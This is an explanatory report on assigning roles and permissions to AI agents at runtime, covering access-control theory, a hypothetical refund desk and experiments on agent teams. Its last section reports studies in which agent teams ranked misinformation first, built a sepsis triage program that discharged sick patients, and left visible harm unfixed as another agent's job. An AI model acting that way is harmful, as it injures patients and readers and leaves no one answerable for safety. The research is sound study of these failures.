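# Changing Roles and Permissions Among AI Agents at Runtime, and Why They Are Hard to Control

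## What are an AI agent's role and permissions, and what does it mean to set them at runtime?

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can plan a step, carry it out with tools such as a file editor or a payment system, look at the result and plan again. Companies have begun to put several agents on one job. Someone then has to decide each agent's role, which is the work it does, and its permissions, which are the files, tools and money it can use. In a fixed-role design, people set both before the work starts and don't change them afterwards. Runtime assignment means that a person, a program or another agent gives, changes or withdraws roles or permissions while the agents are working.

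In mid-2026 many businesses still gave their agents largely fixed roles. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government's industry department, reports from talks with a selection of firms that teams of deliberately connected agents were rare. Where customer service used more than one agent, a router typically passed the query to a specialist in a single step, and often only one agent was active at a time. Coding tools were the exception, because in them an agent starts worker agents and divides the task among them.

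### The parts of an agent team

The model only produces text. When that text includes a request to use a tool, the harness (the software around the model) can carry out the request and return the result to the model as new input. It can also refuse the request or hold it until a person approves. Reid and colleagues use a separate term, "scaffold", for the added software that supplies tools and memory, but here "harness" covers both because both sit outside the model. Developers can run the same agent specification many times. Each running copy has its own context (the text the model is working from) and behaves as a separate agent.

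An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task and hands the parts to other agents. A sub-agent is an agent that another agent has started to do part of its work. *Create custom subagents*, a manual page for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, describes the usual arrangement, in which the sub-agent works in its own context, with its own instructions and tools, and returns only a summary. The main agent decides when to delegate by matching the task against a short description of each available sub-agent.

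Here, "principal" always means the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. Older writing on computer security uses the word differently. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder that the field still relies on, defines a principal as the entity inside the computer system that receives authorisations, which would make the agent itself a principal.

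### A refund desk with fixed roles

A hypothetical retailer runs its refund desk with three agents and is the principal of all three. Customers can ask the agents for anything, but they are not principals, so their requests do not change what the retailer has authorized.

| Agent | Role | Permissions |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Intake agent | Read the customer's message and the order, and write up the case | Read orders; write case files |
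| Refund agent | Decide whether a refund is due, and pay it | Read case files; pay up to $200; propose a larger payment |
| Reviewer agent | Check proposals above $200 | Read orders and case files; approve or reject a proposal |

The intake agent passes a request for $80 to the refund agent, which pays it. For a request for $340, the refund agent proposes the payment, the reviewer agent approves it, and the harness releases the money only when it has both the proposal and the approval. People wrote the instructions and set the permissions before the desk opened, and none of the three agents can change them.

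### Role, permission and authority

An AI agent's role is a piece of text. The refund agent's role is a passage in its system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any task. A model may or may not reliably follow such an instruction, and nothing in the text forces it to. A permission is a setting in the harness. If the intake agent's tool list doesn't include the payment tool, the agent cannot pay, regardless of what it reads or concludes.

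The file that defines a sub-agent in Claude Code contains both the agent's role and its permissions. The body is the system prompt, which Anthropic says "guides the subagent's behavior", and the header lists the agent's tools. The manual gives two examples of an agent named "code-reviewer" that have much the same job but different tools. One has only tools for reading and searching files. The other also has Bash, which runs commands on the computer, so it can do much more than read files, subject to the session's other rules.

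Authority is what the principal has actually approved. It may be recorded in a written policy, a contract or a manager's e-mail, and often no software can read it. *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014), published by the US standards agency NIST, states the general rule that whatever a computer does, it must do on behalf of some person or organisation with the authority to do it.

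An agent's role, permissions and authority can each change while the other two stay the same. Suppose that on Monday a developer rewrites the refund agent's instructions so that it drafts apology letters instead. Its role has changed, but it still has the payment tool with the $200 ceiling, and the retailer's refund policy is unchanged. On Tuesday the developer restores the old instructions, and an engineer raises the ceiling in the harness to $500 for a test. This changes the agent's permissions, so a $450 payment would go through even though the limit in both the instructions and the policy is still $200. On Wednesday, with the ceiling back at $200, the finance director decides that nobody may refund a recalled kettle until the manufacturer has replied. This reduces the agent's authority, although its prompt and permissions are the same as when the desk opened.

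The confused deputy is a classic example of the gap between permission and authority. It is an agent that uses its own permissions to perform an action for a requester who was not entitled to it.

### How organisations tie permissions to roles

Human staff change jobs too, and organisations have a standard method for adjusting what their computer accounts can do. It is role-based access control. An administrator assigns users to roles and attaches permissions to the roles, so that a user gets permissions only by way of a role. Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001), in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, set the scheme out formally. A permission is an approval to perform some operation on some object, such as reading a file or appending a record to a database. Two relations carry the scheme:

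- UA ⊆ USERS × ROLES, the pairs that show which user has which role;
- PA ⊆ PERMISSIONS × ROLES, the pairs that show which permission belongs to which role.

Both are many-to-many. One user can have several roles, and one role can have many users.

There is a further element, the session. A user who logs in opens a session and activates some of the roles that UA allows. The permissions available in session *s* are then

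permissions(*s*) = the union of the permissions of every role *r* active in *s*.

An administrator might assign a user both an intake role and a refund role. With only the intake role active, the user can read orders but cannot pay refunds. Activating the refund role lets the user pay them, and deactivating it removes that permission. Neither step changes which roles the user is assigned or which permissions each role carries. Roles can also form a hierarchy, in which a senior role inherits all the permissions of the roles below it.

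Roles are attractive mostly because they simplify administration. When someone moves to another department, the administrator removes one role and adds another instead of revoking the old permissions one at a time. NIST, citing the Research Triangle Institute, reported that most users in enterprises of 500 or more were under role-based control by 2010. Ferraiolo and colleagues define a user as a human being for simplicity, but note that the definition could extend to "intelligent autonomous agents".

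That extension needs care because "role" means something different for AI agents. In role-based access control, a role includes permissions. An agent's role is text in a prompt, and it grants no permissions unless a developer has built the harness so that changing one also changes the other. Only some harnesses work this way.

Two rules govern how much an assignment should allow. The first, least privilege, is that each agent, program or person should hold only the permissions its task needs. In Saltzer and Schroeder's classic statement, reprinted for a university course in Levchenko's *Principles* (2017), everyone and everything should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". They gave two reasons. Narrow permissions limit the damage from an accident or error, and they shorten an investigation because fewer programs could have misused a given privilege.

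Separation of duties is the rule that whoever proposes a sensitive action may not also approve it. Saltzer and Schroeder described a similar safeguard, a lock that needs two keys, like those on bank safe-deposit boxes. If different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the box. Ferraiolo and colleagues say separation of duties is meant to ensure that fraud or a major error requires several people to collude. In their example, one role requests expenditures and another approves them.

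They write such a rule as a set of roles paired with a number *n* of at least 2. The static version forbids assigning any user to *n* or more roles from the set. With the set {refund, reviewer} and *n* = 2, no agent at the desk could be assigned both roles. A larger *n* allows a looser rule, such as one that forbids anyone from having three of the four roles in a purchasing department. The dynamic version restricts activation rather than assignment, so no session may have *n* or more of the roles active at once. Under a dynamic rule, one agent could be assigned both the refund and reviewer roles, and do refunds in one session and reviews in another.

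The dynamic version also serves least privilege. A user's permissions change from hour to hour with the task and should not outlast it. Ferraiolo and colleagues call this aim "timely revocation of trust". They add that designers had generally ignored it for expediency, because it is complex to do without such rules.

### Deciding each request from its circumstances

Plain role-based control handles the refund desk's $200 ceiling awkwardly, because a permission in that scheme joins an operation to an object, and an amount is neither. A developer could define "pay a small refund" as its own operation and attach it to the refund role. But if the retailer wants three spending limits, in four countries, for two classes of goods, giving each combination its own role takes 24 roles. Hu and colleagues use the established term "role explosion" for this and trace it to decisions that depend on several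 factors at once, such as where a person is and whether they have had recent training.

Under attribute-based access control, when a subject (a person or program) asks to perform an operation on an object, the control software compares the attributes of both, along with current conditions such as the time or threat level, against a written policy. It then allows or blocks the operation. In a hospital example from Hu and colleagues, a rule lets every nurse practitioner in the cardiology department view the records of heart patients. Because the rule doesn't name individual nurses or patients, a new nurse with the right attributes gets access without anyone changing the rule or the records.

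At the refund desk, such a rule might allow a payment if the agent's role is "refund", the amount is at most $200, the courier delivered the order within the past 30 days, and the order has had no earlier refund. Role is only one of several attributes here, so Hu and colleagues treat role-based control as, in some ways, a special case of attribute-based control. The drawback is that a large organisation needs more infrastructure to maintain the attributes, distribute the policies and keep both consistent.

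A policy of this kind can allow one request and deny another without any runtime assignment. If the refund agent may pay $80 but not $340, its permissions are the same for both requests, because people fixed the whole rule in advance. Changing an attribute that the rule depends on is a runtime assignment. If an orchestrator sets an agent's role attribute to "refund", that agent's next payment request gets a different decision, even though the policy is unchanged.

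### What can change while the agents work

Five kinds of event make up runtime assignment, and real systems already support most of them.

1. Assigning a role. An agent receives new instructions about its job. In Claude Code a user can edit the file that defines a sub-agent, or ask the agent to write one, and the program picks up the change within seconds if it is already watching the folder. The next delegation uses the new definition. Because the same file contains the tool list, a single edit can alter role and permissions together.

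2. Handing over a task. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs*, a guide for developers, separates two ways of doing this. In a hand-off, control moves to the specialist, which then owns the reply to the user. Alternatively, a manager agent calls the specialist as a tool, gets a result back and stays responsible for the answer. The guide's own sample code has a triage agent that can hand over to a billing agent or a refund agent. To the model, as OpenAI explains elsewhere, the hand-off looks like one more tool, with a name such as "transfer_to_refund_agent". People write the menu of possible hand-offs beforehand, and the model picks from it during the conversation.

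3. Starting a sub-agent. The new agent usually begins without its parent's conversation. The parent passes on only the prompt it writes, according to Anthropic, so that prompt has to contain any file path or earlier decision the sub-agent will need. Permissions travel by another route. Claude Code's built-in sub-agents inherit the permission rules of the parent conversation, and most run with fewer tools; the one called Explore, for searching code, cannot write or edit files. Starting a sub-agent is itself something a harness can forbid, and in Claude Code a user does so by denying the tool that starts them.

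4. Granting an extra permission. An agent gets access that its original set did not include, perhaps to one more database. Each grant has a holder, a scope and a duration, and the scope can be wider than the occasion for it. When a Claude Code user adds an "allow" rule to the settings so that a sub-agent from an installed plugin can do its job, the rule applies to the entire session.

5. Revoking a permission. Someone withdraws access that an agent held before. Saltzer and Schroeder wanted the system to check every access to every object. Where a program saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check, they wrote, it must update what it remembers whenever the authority changes.

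An agent can hand a task to another agent, or be given a new role, without any change in permissions. The developer decides which of these changes happen together. OpenAI's guide advises starting with one agent where possible and adding another only when part of the work needs different instructions, tools or policy.

### The refund desk with roles that change

The retailer now rebuilds its desk, hoping a flexible team will clear the queue faster. It adds an orchestrator, runs several copies of each agent, and lets the agents swap roles and start helpers. The harness records each agent's current role and looks up that role's permissions at every request, so at this desk an agent's permissions change with its role.

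On the morning after a public holiday, 900 requests are waiting. At nine o'clock the orchestrator gives two intake agents the refund role, which lets each of them pay refunds of up to $200. A customer tells one of them that a parcel never came, and the agent starts a helper to check the courier's delivery records. No role at the desk includes access to those records, so the harness grants the helper permission to read them for one hour. The helper finds no delivery. The refund is $340, which is over the agent's limit, so the agent proposes it and hands the case to a reviewer. By ten the reviewers have fallen behind, and the orchestrator turns a refund agent into a reviewer, which removes its permission to pay refunds and adds permission to approve them. When the hour is up, the harness revokes the helper's access. The retailer's policy that one agent may decide on refunds up to $200 and that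 larger ones require two agents has not changed all morning.

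## How do agent teams assign roles at runtime, and do they work better for it?

An orchestrator can change an agent's role at runtime, for example by turning a refund agent into a reviewer. Teams of robots and software agents already swapped roles in the 1990s, under rules that people had written. Today's teams can also invent roles that nobody listed beforehand, because a language model can take up a new role from a few sentences of text. There is little evidence that changing roles at runtime makes teams work better. Most experiments compare one kind of runtime assignment with another, or a team with a single agent, and very few compare changing roles with fixed ones.

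### Role switching before language models

In simulated robot soccer, two teams of eleven programs play each other, and all the players share one unreliable channel for short messages. The simplest design gives each player one position for the whole match. Stone and Veloso (1999) argued in *Task Decomposition, Dynamic Role Assignment, and Low-Bandwidth Communication for Real-Time Strategic Teamwork* that a team with fixed positions cannot adjust when a robot breaks down. Their players stored a "locker-room agreement" before the match. It contained several formations, each a set of eleven roles, and rules for changing formation or position during play.

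Each player could apply the rules alone. The team began with four defenders, four midfielders and two forwards. If it trailed by at least as many goals as there were minutes left, it moved to an attacking formation with four forwards, and if it led by that much, it moved to one with eight defenders. Every player could follow the score and the clock, so they could all switch together without a message. For individual swaps, the agreement ranked positions by importance. A player left its position only for a more important one, unless chasing the ball had already drawn it away. After a swap, teammates could be wrong about who was playing where, because each player knew for certain only its own role. Stone and Veloso therefore designed behaviours that still worked when a player's information about the team was out of date, and had players state their current position in every message.

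They then played the flexible team against a rigid one that was otherwise identical. Over 38 games, the flexible team won 26 and lost 6. When it also had set-plays, which are rehearsed moves for kick-offs and corners, it won 34 and lost 1. "Flexible" also covered players who kept their position but moved about within it to follow the ball, so the results don't show how much the role swaps contributed.

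*Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) presents STEAM, a model of teamwork based on commitments between team members. Agents form joint intentions, monitor whether the team's roles are still filled, and repair the team when one is not. Tambe applied STEAM in three domains. People had written the roles in advance, and the agents only chose among them.

### The first language-model teams

The best-known early teams of language models had fixed roles. ChatDev gave its agents software-engineering jobs and ran them as a pipeline. MetaGPT built standard operating procedures into the way its agents passed work along. AgentVerse added a recruiter, an agent that reads the task and then picks a team for it, so it was already assigning roles at runtime. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (Dochkina, 2026) groups all three as systems whose structure people impose from outside, but that description fits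 ChatDev and MetaGPT better than AgentVerse.

*Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), gives a common reason for dividing work into roles. A single agent that needs many different skills runs into conflicts over its instructions, limited context and objectives.

### How current teams decide who does what

Suppose the retailer asks a team of agents to write a plan for recalling the faulty kettle. Dochkina tested four ways for such a team to assign roles.

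In a team with a coordinator, that agent reads the task and decides which roles the plan needs, such as a lawyer, a logistics planner and someone to write to customers. It gives each of the other agents a role and a phase of the work, and they work in parallel.

When agents choose in turn, they work without a plan like this. They act in a fixed order, and each reads the finished work of all the agents before it. The first might set out the retailer's legal duties. The next sees that this part is done and takes on the returns process. An agent near the end may find nothing useful to add and can skip the task.

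Agents can also announce their intended roles at the same time, read each other's announcements and then commit. If two agents both announce "lawyer", one can switch to avoid duplicating the work, but both might switch and leave no one to do the legal part. In the most independent arrangement, all agents choose at the same time, using a record of who did what on earlier tasks but without seeing each other's current choices.

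| Arrangement | Who picks the role | What the picker sees | Calls to the model for N agents |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Coordinator | One agent, for all the others | The task | N + 1 |
| Choosing in turn | Each agent | Finished work of earlier agents | N, one after another |
| Announcing first | Each agent | Everyone's stated intention | 2N, in two parallel rounds |
| Choosing at once | Each agent | Roles from earlier tasks | N, in parallel |
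| Starting specialists | An orchestrator | The state of the work so far | Depends on how many it starts |

An orchestrator that starts specialists has no standing team. It creates each sub-agent when it sees a need for one. Gao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *SwarmBench*, write its choice for sub-agent *i* as

φᵢ = (rᵢ, mᵢ, τᵢ, cᵢ)

where rᵢ is the role description, mᵢ the model that runs the agent, τᵢ the set of tools it can use, and cᵢ the context it starts from. For the kettle recall, the orchestrator might start an agent whose role is to find the affected orders. It could give that agent a cheap model, read access to the order database and a list of batch numbers. The tool set is a permission, so this arrangement can settle an agent's role and its permissions in one step. The other four arrangements settle only the role.

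The orchestrator also has to decide how much context to give a new sub-agent. *AOrchestra* (2026) describes a system that creates sub-agents in this way, and compares three choices of context while keeping the model, tools and instructions the same. On tasks of medium difficulty, sub-agents scored 89 with context selected by the orchestrator, 81 with none and 78 with all the context. On the hardest tasks, all three versions scored 75.

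### An experiment in letting agents choose

Dochkina reports more than 25,000 task runs, although the three series in the paper add up to 20,810. The runs cover eight models, teams of 4 to 256 agents and eight protocols, but the paper gives detailed results only for the four protocols described above. The tasks had four levels of difficulty. The easiest involved a single subject, such as a security review of one programming interface. The hardest were disputes with no single right answer, such as one between a chief executive, the legal department and the finance chief. A separate language model marked each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The quality score is the total divided by 16, so it ranges from 0.25 to 1.

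The main result comes from teams of 16 agents on tasks with several dependent phases, such as planning a company's move to a new security system. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, teams whose agents chose in turn scored 0.875 and teams with a coordinator scored 0.767, a gain of 14%, or a little under two marks out of 16. Choosing in turn also scored higher with two open models, DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713). The difference was statistically significant for all three models.

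A smaller pilot compared all four protocols, using eight agents on GPT-4.1-mini and a mix of multi-phase tasks and disputes. Choosing in turn scored 0.724, the coordinator 0.640, announcing first 0.510 and choosing simultaneously 0.503. Dochkina attributes the 44% gap between the best and worst protocols to the information each agent had. Agents that chose simultaneously duplicated roles because they could not see one another, whereas agents that chose in turn could read what earlier agents had produced, which is a better guide than an announcement or a record of past work.

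The agents did not settle into fixed roles. Eight agents produced 5,006 different role names, and 64 agents produced 5,010. These counts probably overstate how much the agents' behaviour varied, since "risk analyst" and "risk assessment lead" may describe the same work. Still, a harness like the refund desk's, which looks up permissions by role, would have had no entry for most of these names.

Choosing in turn is slow because each agent waits for the one before it. Very large teams brought no benefit. In a separate series on the easiest tasks, quality was 0.964 with 64 agents and 0.967 with 256. The larger team cost 4.6 times as much, and about 45% of its agents did not take part.

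### Changing roles against fixed ones

Dochkina calls assigning roles in advance an "anti-pattern" and concludes that developers should stop doing it. The 14% gain cannot support that advice, because the coordinator also assigns roles at runtime, after reading each task. Roles changed in both teams, and the teams differed in who chose them.

Agents that worked in turn also read their predecessors' finished work, while the coordinator's agents worked in parallel. Reading earlier drafts would probably improve a long plan no matter who had picked the roles. Separating the two effects would require running agents in the same order, with the same view of earlier work, but with roles written beforehand, and the paper reports no such run.

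Dochkina's paper contains one direct comparison with fixed roles, and the result is much weaker. Teams of eight agents worked either with fixed roles or in a free-form arrangement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a gain of 3.5%, or about a third of a mark out of 16. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with free roles and 0.574 with fixed ones, a loss of 9.6%, or nearly a whole mark. Dochkina gives no p-value for either difference.

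Dochkina interprets the results to mean that free choice helps only models above a certain level of ability, but two models are a slim basis for a threshold. GLM-5, which is supposed to fall below it, also did 12% better choosing in turn than with a coordinator. If the same model can lose to fixed roles in one test and beat a coordinator in another, beating a coordinator is weak evidence that free choice would beat fixed roles.

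Comparisons across the paper's experiments don't resolve this, because the set-ups differed in more than their roles, including in team size. In support of free choice, Dochkina cites Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 0.689 in a structured set-up with fixed roles and 0.875 when its agents chose their roles in turn. DeepSeek v3.2's score, however, fell from 0.978 to 0.829.

Flexible teams may have a clearer advantage when something breaks, as Stone and Veloso argued for robots. Dochkina removed agents from teams of 32, or replaced the model behind a quarter of them. A design that matched agents to subtasks by skill scored 0.959 on a resilience index, and one with fixed roles scored 0.844. The two designs also coordinated differently, so roles are only one possible cause of the difference in scores.

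All the tasks in the paper were synthetic, and language models did all the grading. Dochkina acknowledges that these judges may favour long answers. The agents produced written solutions, and the experiment did not vary what any of them could read, change or spend, so it gives no evidence about the effects of changing permissions.

### When a team beats a single agent

How a team assigns its roles matters less if one agent could do the job better alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models and six benchmarks in 260 configurations. All had the same tools and instructions, and matched computing budgets. The teams differed in who could communicate with whom. In the first kind, the agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. The second had an orchestrator with sub-agents,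 the third had agents debating as equals, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with some discussion between sub-agents. Results for the second kind depended heavily on the task.

| Type of work | Score of a single agent | Change with an orchestrator and sub-agents |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Financial analysis | 0.349 | +80.8% |
| Web research | 0.318 | +0.2% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 0.629 | −1.2% |
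| Software repair | 0.522 | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 0.344 | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 0.568 | −50.3% |

The worst result was a 70% loss on Minecraft planning by agents that worked separately. The mean change across all team types and benchmarks was −0.3%.

Using a team improved financial analysis because the work splits naturally. One sub-agent read regulatory news, another searched company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. Crafting a wall in Minecraft takes three steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the blocks and crafted the wall. The orchestrated team assigned the recipe to one agent and had another check an inventory that every agent could already see. Only the third agent did any necessary work, and the messages among the agents used up the budget for reasoning.

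The case for teams weakened as the study grew. *Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) summarised an earlier version for Google, with 180 configurations. The later version added software repair and command-line tasks, where the largest gain from any team was 1.7%. Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to hurt performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Their strongest models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which newer models have since overtaken. If the 45% rule still holds, fewer tasks will now be worth giving to a team.

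None of this evidence compares changing roles with fixed ones. The orchestrator divided each financial task as it arrived, so the 80.8% gain shows that dividing labour at runtime can beat a single agent. But a team with the same three roles fixed in advance might have done just as well.

Gao and colleagues leave a similar gap. They had various models orchestrate teams on eight kinds of task, and the best, GPT-5.4, averaged 50.5. The best single agent averaged 24.4, but only the models available as sub-agents were tested alone, and GPT-5.4 was not among them. Claude Haiku 4.5 was tested in both roles. It averaged 33.1 as an orchestrator and 23.8 alone, though it did worse as an orchestrator on batches of file downloads (34.3 against 40.1). Even this comparison is uneven, because Haiku could choose other models for its sub-agents. In *MAS-Orchestra* (2026), an orchestrator learned to start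 more sub-agents as tasks became more complex, but this did not necessarily raise its score above a single agent's.

### Fixed assignments, free ones and none

Assigning roles at runtime can beat a good fixed assignment only if the best assignment varies from case to case and whoever assigns the roles can tell which is best in each.

Who gets which role matters when a team mixes different models. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) reports that mixed teams gained up to 44% in accuracy when each model had the role it was better at, and that swapping the roles within the same pair could lower accuracy by 36%. In *Dynamic Role Assignment for Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), giving different models random roles in a debate sometimes worked better than using one model throughout and sometimes worked worse. The paper proposes assigning roles based on each model's capabilities and the problem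 being debated. But a developer who learns that one model plans better and another executes better can assign those roles once, so the case for assigning them at runtime depends on how often the best assignment changes.

Agents also make poor use of the expert among them. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, put four models in a team without assigned roles, let them talk for four rounds and took a majority vote. On five benchmarks, the teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their best member. They fell short even when told who the expert was, because they tended to look for a compromise between expert and inexpert views. A team that settles its own roles by discussion could well identify the right agent for a job and still not defer to it.

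*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest test of assigning work in advance against assigning it at runtime. Teams of up to five agents, all running the same model, worked through twenty programming subtasks. In one experiment, each agent received its subtasks in advance. In the other, agents claimed subtasks while exchanging messages. The median team with advance assignments finished 1.36 times as fast as a single agent, while the median self-claiming team was slower than a single agent, at 0.88 times its speed. Median test failures were 4 with advance assignments and 19 without.

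The self-claiming agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's finished work and started subtasks before the parts they depended on existed. A harness that let only one agent at a time claim a subtask or edit a file would probably have prevented many of the collisions. The one advantage of self-claiming was that fast agents could pick up work that slow ones had not reached, and the typical wait for the slowest teammate fell from 2.64 seconds to 1.42. Mieczkowski and colleagues varied who did which subtask, but every agent had the same general job, so their result is only indirect evidence about roles.

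A newer experiment, *Beyond Division of Labor* (Yang, Thakur and colleagues, 2026), compared a team of a planner, an executor and a reviewer with a team without roles, whose three agents all received the same general instruction to continue the work. Both teams had the same number of working cycles. When the reviewer, or the third agent in the team without roles, approved an answer, an outside evaluator that knew the solution checked it and returned a hint if it was wrong.

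Roles made the agents divide the work, but they did not improve the first answer with any of the three models tested. The larger difference was in how often teams corrected wrong answers. On 1,600 competition mathematics problems with the open model gemma-4, the team without roles corrected 60.9% of its wrong first answers, compared with 22.2% for the team with roles. Final accuracy was 92.1% without roles and 84.6% with them.

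This result is weaker evidence for dropping roles than it looks, because the team without roles asked for feedback far more often. On the problems that each team first got wrong, the team without roles submitted an average of 3.20 answers per problem, counting the first, while the team with roles submitted 1.27 because its reviewer kept withholding approval. Yang and colleagues then kept the role instructions word for word but submitted the team's answer in every cycle, regardless of the reviewer's decision. On a subset of 400 problems, the share of failures corrected rose from 19.8% to 61.3%. Much of the apparent disadvantage of fixed roles therefore seems to have come from the reviewer's control over submissions, which a developer can change without altering the rest of the team. However, a wrong submission in this experiment carried no penalty and returned a hint. At the refund desk, submitting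 an answer would mean making a payment, and the retailer put a reviewer there to stop wrong payments.

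## Do fixed roles make a team of agents safer?

Experiments so far give only limited support to the idea that fixed roles make a team safer by ensuring that each agent knows its duties and a reviewer stays a reviewer. In several experiments, agents with clearly bounded jobs did those jobs but let through harm that a single agent tended to catch. This suggests that clear duties are not enough to keep a team safe. No experiment has yet compared the safety of fixed and changing roles, so we don't know whether changing roles would be better or worse.

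### What clear duties can and can't do

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 ways in which teams of agents can fail. In one simulation, agents did well when their assignments were very clear, because they followed them, and when the assignments were very vague, because they sorted out the work themselves. They did worst in between, when their attempts to adapt clashed with their instructions. In another simulation, agents drifted out of their roles when the team shared its rewards and idle agents were penalised. Both results support giving agents clear roles that they can't easily leave.

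The same researchers also found a drawback when they gave ambiguous requests to small pipelines of agents running GPT-4o, an older model. In the travel pipeline, a planner wrote an itinerary and four booking agents made the reservations. When the destination could have been any of several places called Springfield, the planner picked one without asking. The travel and trading pipelines never asked for clarification, while GPT-4o working alone always did. This is weak evidence, because there were only three runs per condition and each agent could speak only once. But it fits larger experiments, where agents completed their own step and left doubts about the whole task unresolved.

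### Teams that were more effective and less ethical

*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams running the same model. Each of the 12 tasks had a business goal that conflicted with an ethical one. Ten were consulting jobs based on cases brought by US regulators, and two were software projects. With Claude Opus 4.1, teams on average did better than single agents on the business goals and worse on ethics.

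In one consulting job, a bank wanted to earn more from lending, and its most profitable customers were often poor. A single agent refused to target them and proposed a different plan. The team proposed finding such customers by postcode and offering them automatic refinancing. On a scale from 0 to 1, the single agent scored 0.1 for business and 1.0 for ethics, while the team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, according to a blog post with the same title by Shen and colleagues.

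Refusals explained only about a fifth of the gap in ethics scores between single agents and teams. Single agents refused more often, and a refusal earned a perfect score. On the seven-point scale, single agents led by 2.92 points with refusals included and by 2.27 without them. Human raters who didn't know which system had written each proposal also rated the teams' proposals as less ethical.

One software run shows how dividing the work can cause this. The task was to build a program that recommends news articles, attracts many views and avoids misinformation. One agent wrote documentation that listed reducing misinformation as a goal. Another wrote the ranking code, which put the articles with the highest misinformation scores first. Neither saw the other's work. Misinformation made up 88% of the team's top 50 articles, compared with 20% for a single agent.

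The gap depended on the model. With Opus 4.5, it almost disappeared on the consulting jobs and a medical software task but stayed the same size on the news task. GPT models showed no consistent gap. Team structure mattered much less. Shen and colleagues found that it had only small effects across 90 consulting teams that varied in size, hierarchy and mix of roles.

### A program that decides who gets treated

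In *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues used the same tasks to study why teams behave differently. In their main experiment, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents get 400 patient records to work with, and the researchers test the program on 100 others, 28 of which are sepsis cases. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending at most $1,000 per patient on average.

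No program can meet both goals. Catching 95% of 28 cases means treating at least 27 patients, so the average cost is at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it catches at most half of the sepsis cases. The agents have to decide how far to favour staying within the budget over catching more cases, or the reverse. The safety score is the share of sepsis cases the program catches.

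The standard team has one project manager and eight coders, all running the same model. People fixed these general roles in advance, but the manager decides at runtime which coder builds what. It divides the program into eight modules and gives one to each coder, so each has a bounded job. The coders cannot message each other. The researchers compared this team with a single coder that had the whole task, running each set-up about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

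| Model | Sepsis task: team's safety score against a single agent's | News task: the same |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | −3 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 | −17 |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 | −12 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 | −14 |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 | −15 |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, had the largest gap on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task, so a developer can't use a model's result on one task to predict how a team will do on another. A small gap doesn't mean the team is safe, either. Sonnet 4.6 teams scored only 1 point below a single agent, yet a change to the team's instructions later raised their score by 19 points.

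The sepsis score measures caution more than skill. A program that treats everybody catches every case, and 31% of all runs caught every case. A low score could come from a faulty program or from a decision to save money. Srinivasan and colleagues use the single agent's balance as the standard because they argue it reflects how a fully informed decision-maker would weigh the two goals. That seems reasonable when a missed case is fatal, although the instructions did not rank the goals.

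The news task had a similar conflict. The program had to choose 50 articles from a set of 90. Half of the 90 were misinformation, and these attracted more views. Because only 45 articles were genuine, at least 10% of any selection had to be misinformation, so even a program that ignored views could not meet the target of at most 5%.

On the consulting jobs, teams of eleven or twelve agents wrote proposals, and a language model scored the proposals' ethics from 1 to 7. Opus 4.1 teams scored clearly lower than a single agent. Opus 4.7 teams scored 0.8 to 0.95 points lower when their instructions put business first. The other models had smaller gaps.

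### Why agents let harm through

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility. Social psychologists use this term for what happens when each bystander at an emergency leaves it to someone else to help. Here the term describes how agents behave during the work, not who is to blame afterwards.

Agents in the sepsis task can fail to take responsibility at two points. Each coder may test its own module without running the whole program on real records, so nobody learns that the program is sending sick patients home. Or a coder may see the problem but leave it alone because the fault is outside its own module. To measure this, the researchers had Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the whole program, saw patients come to harm and tried to fix the problem, with a quotation to support each finding.

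With Mythos Preview, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and they found harm less often. When they did find it, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said fixing it was another agent's job, some argued it didn't need fixing, and some said nothing. Averaged over the five models, an agent found harm in about 27% of the standard team's runs.

Leaving another coder's module alone is often sensible. Developers train agents to follow instructions closely, and a coder that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also cause harm. The problem in these teams was that no agent was assigned to make the finished program safe.

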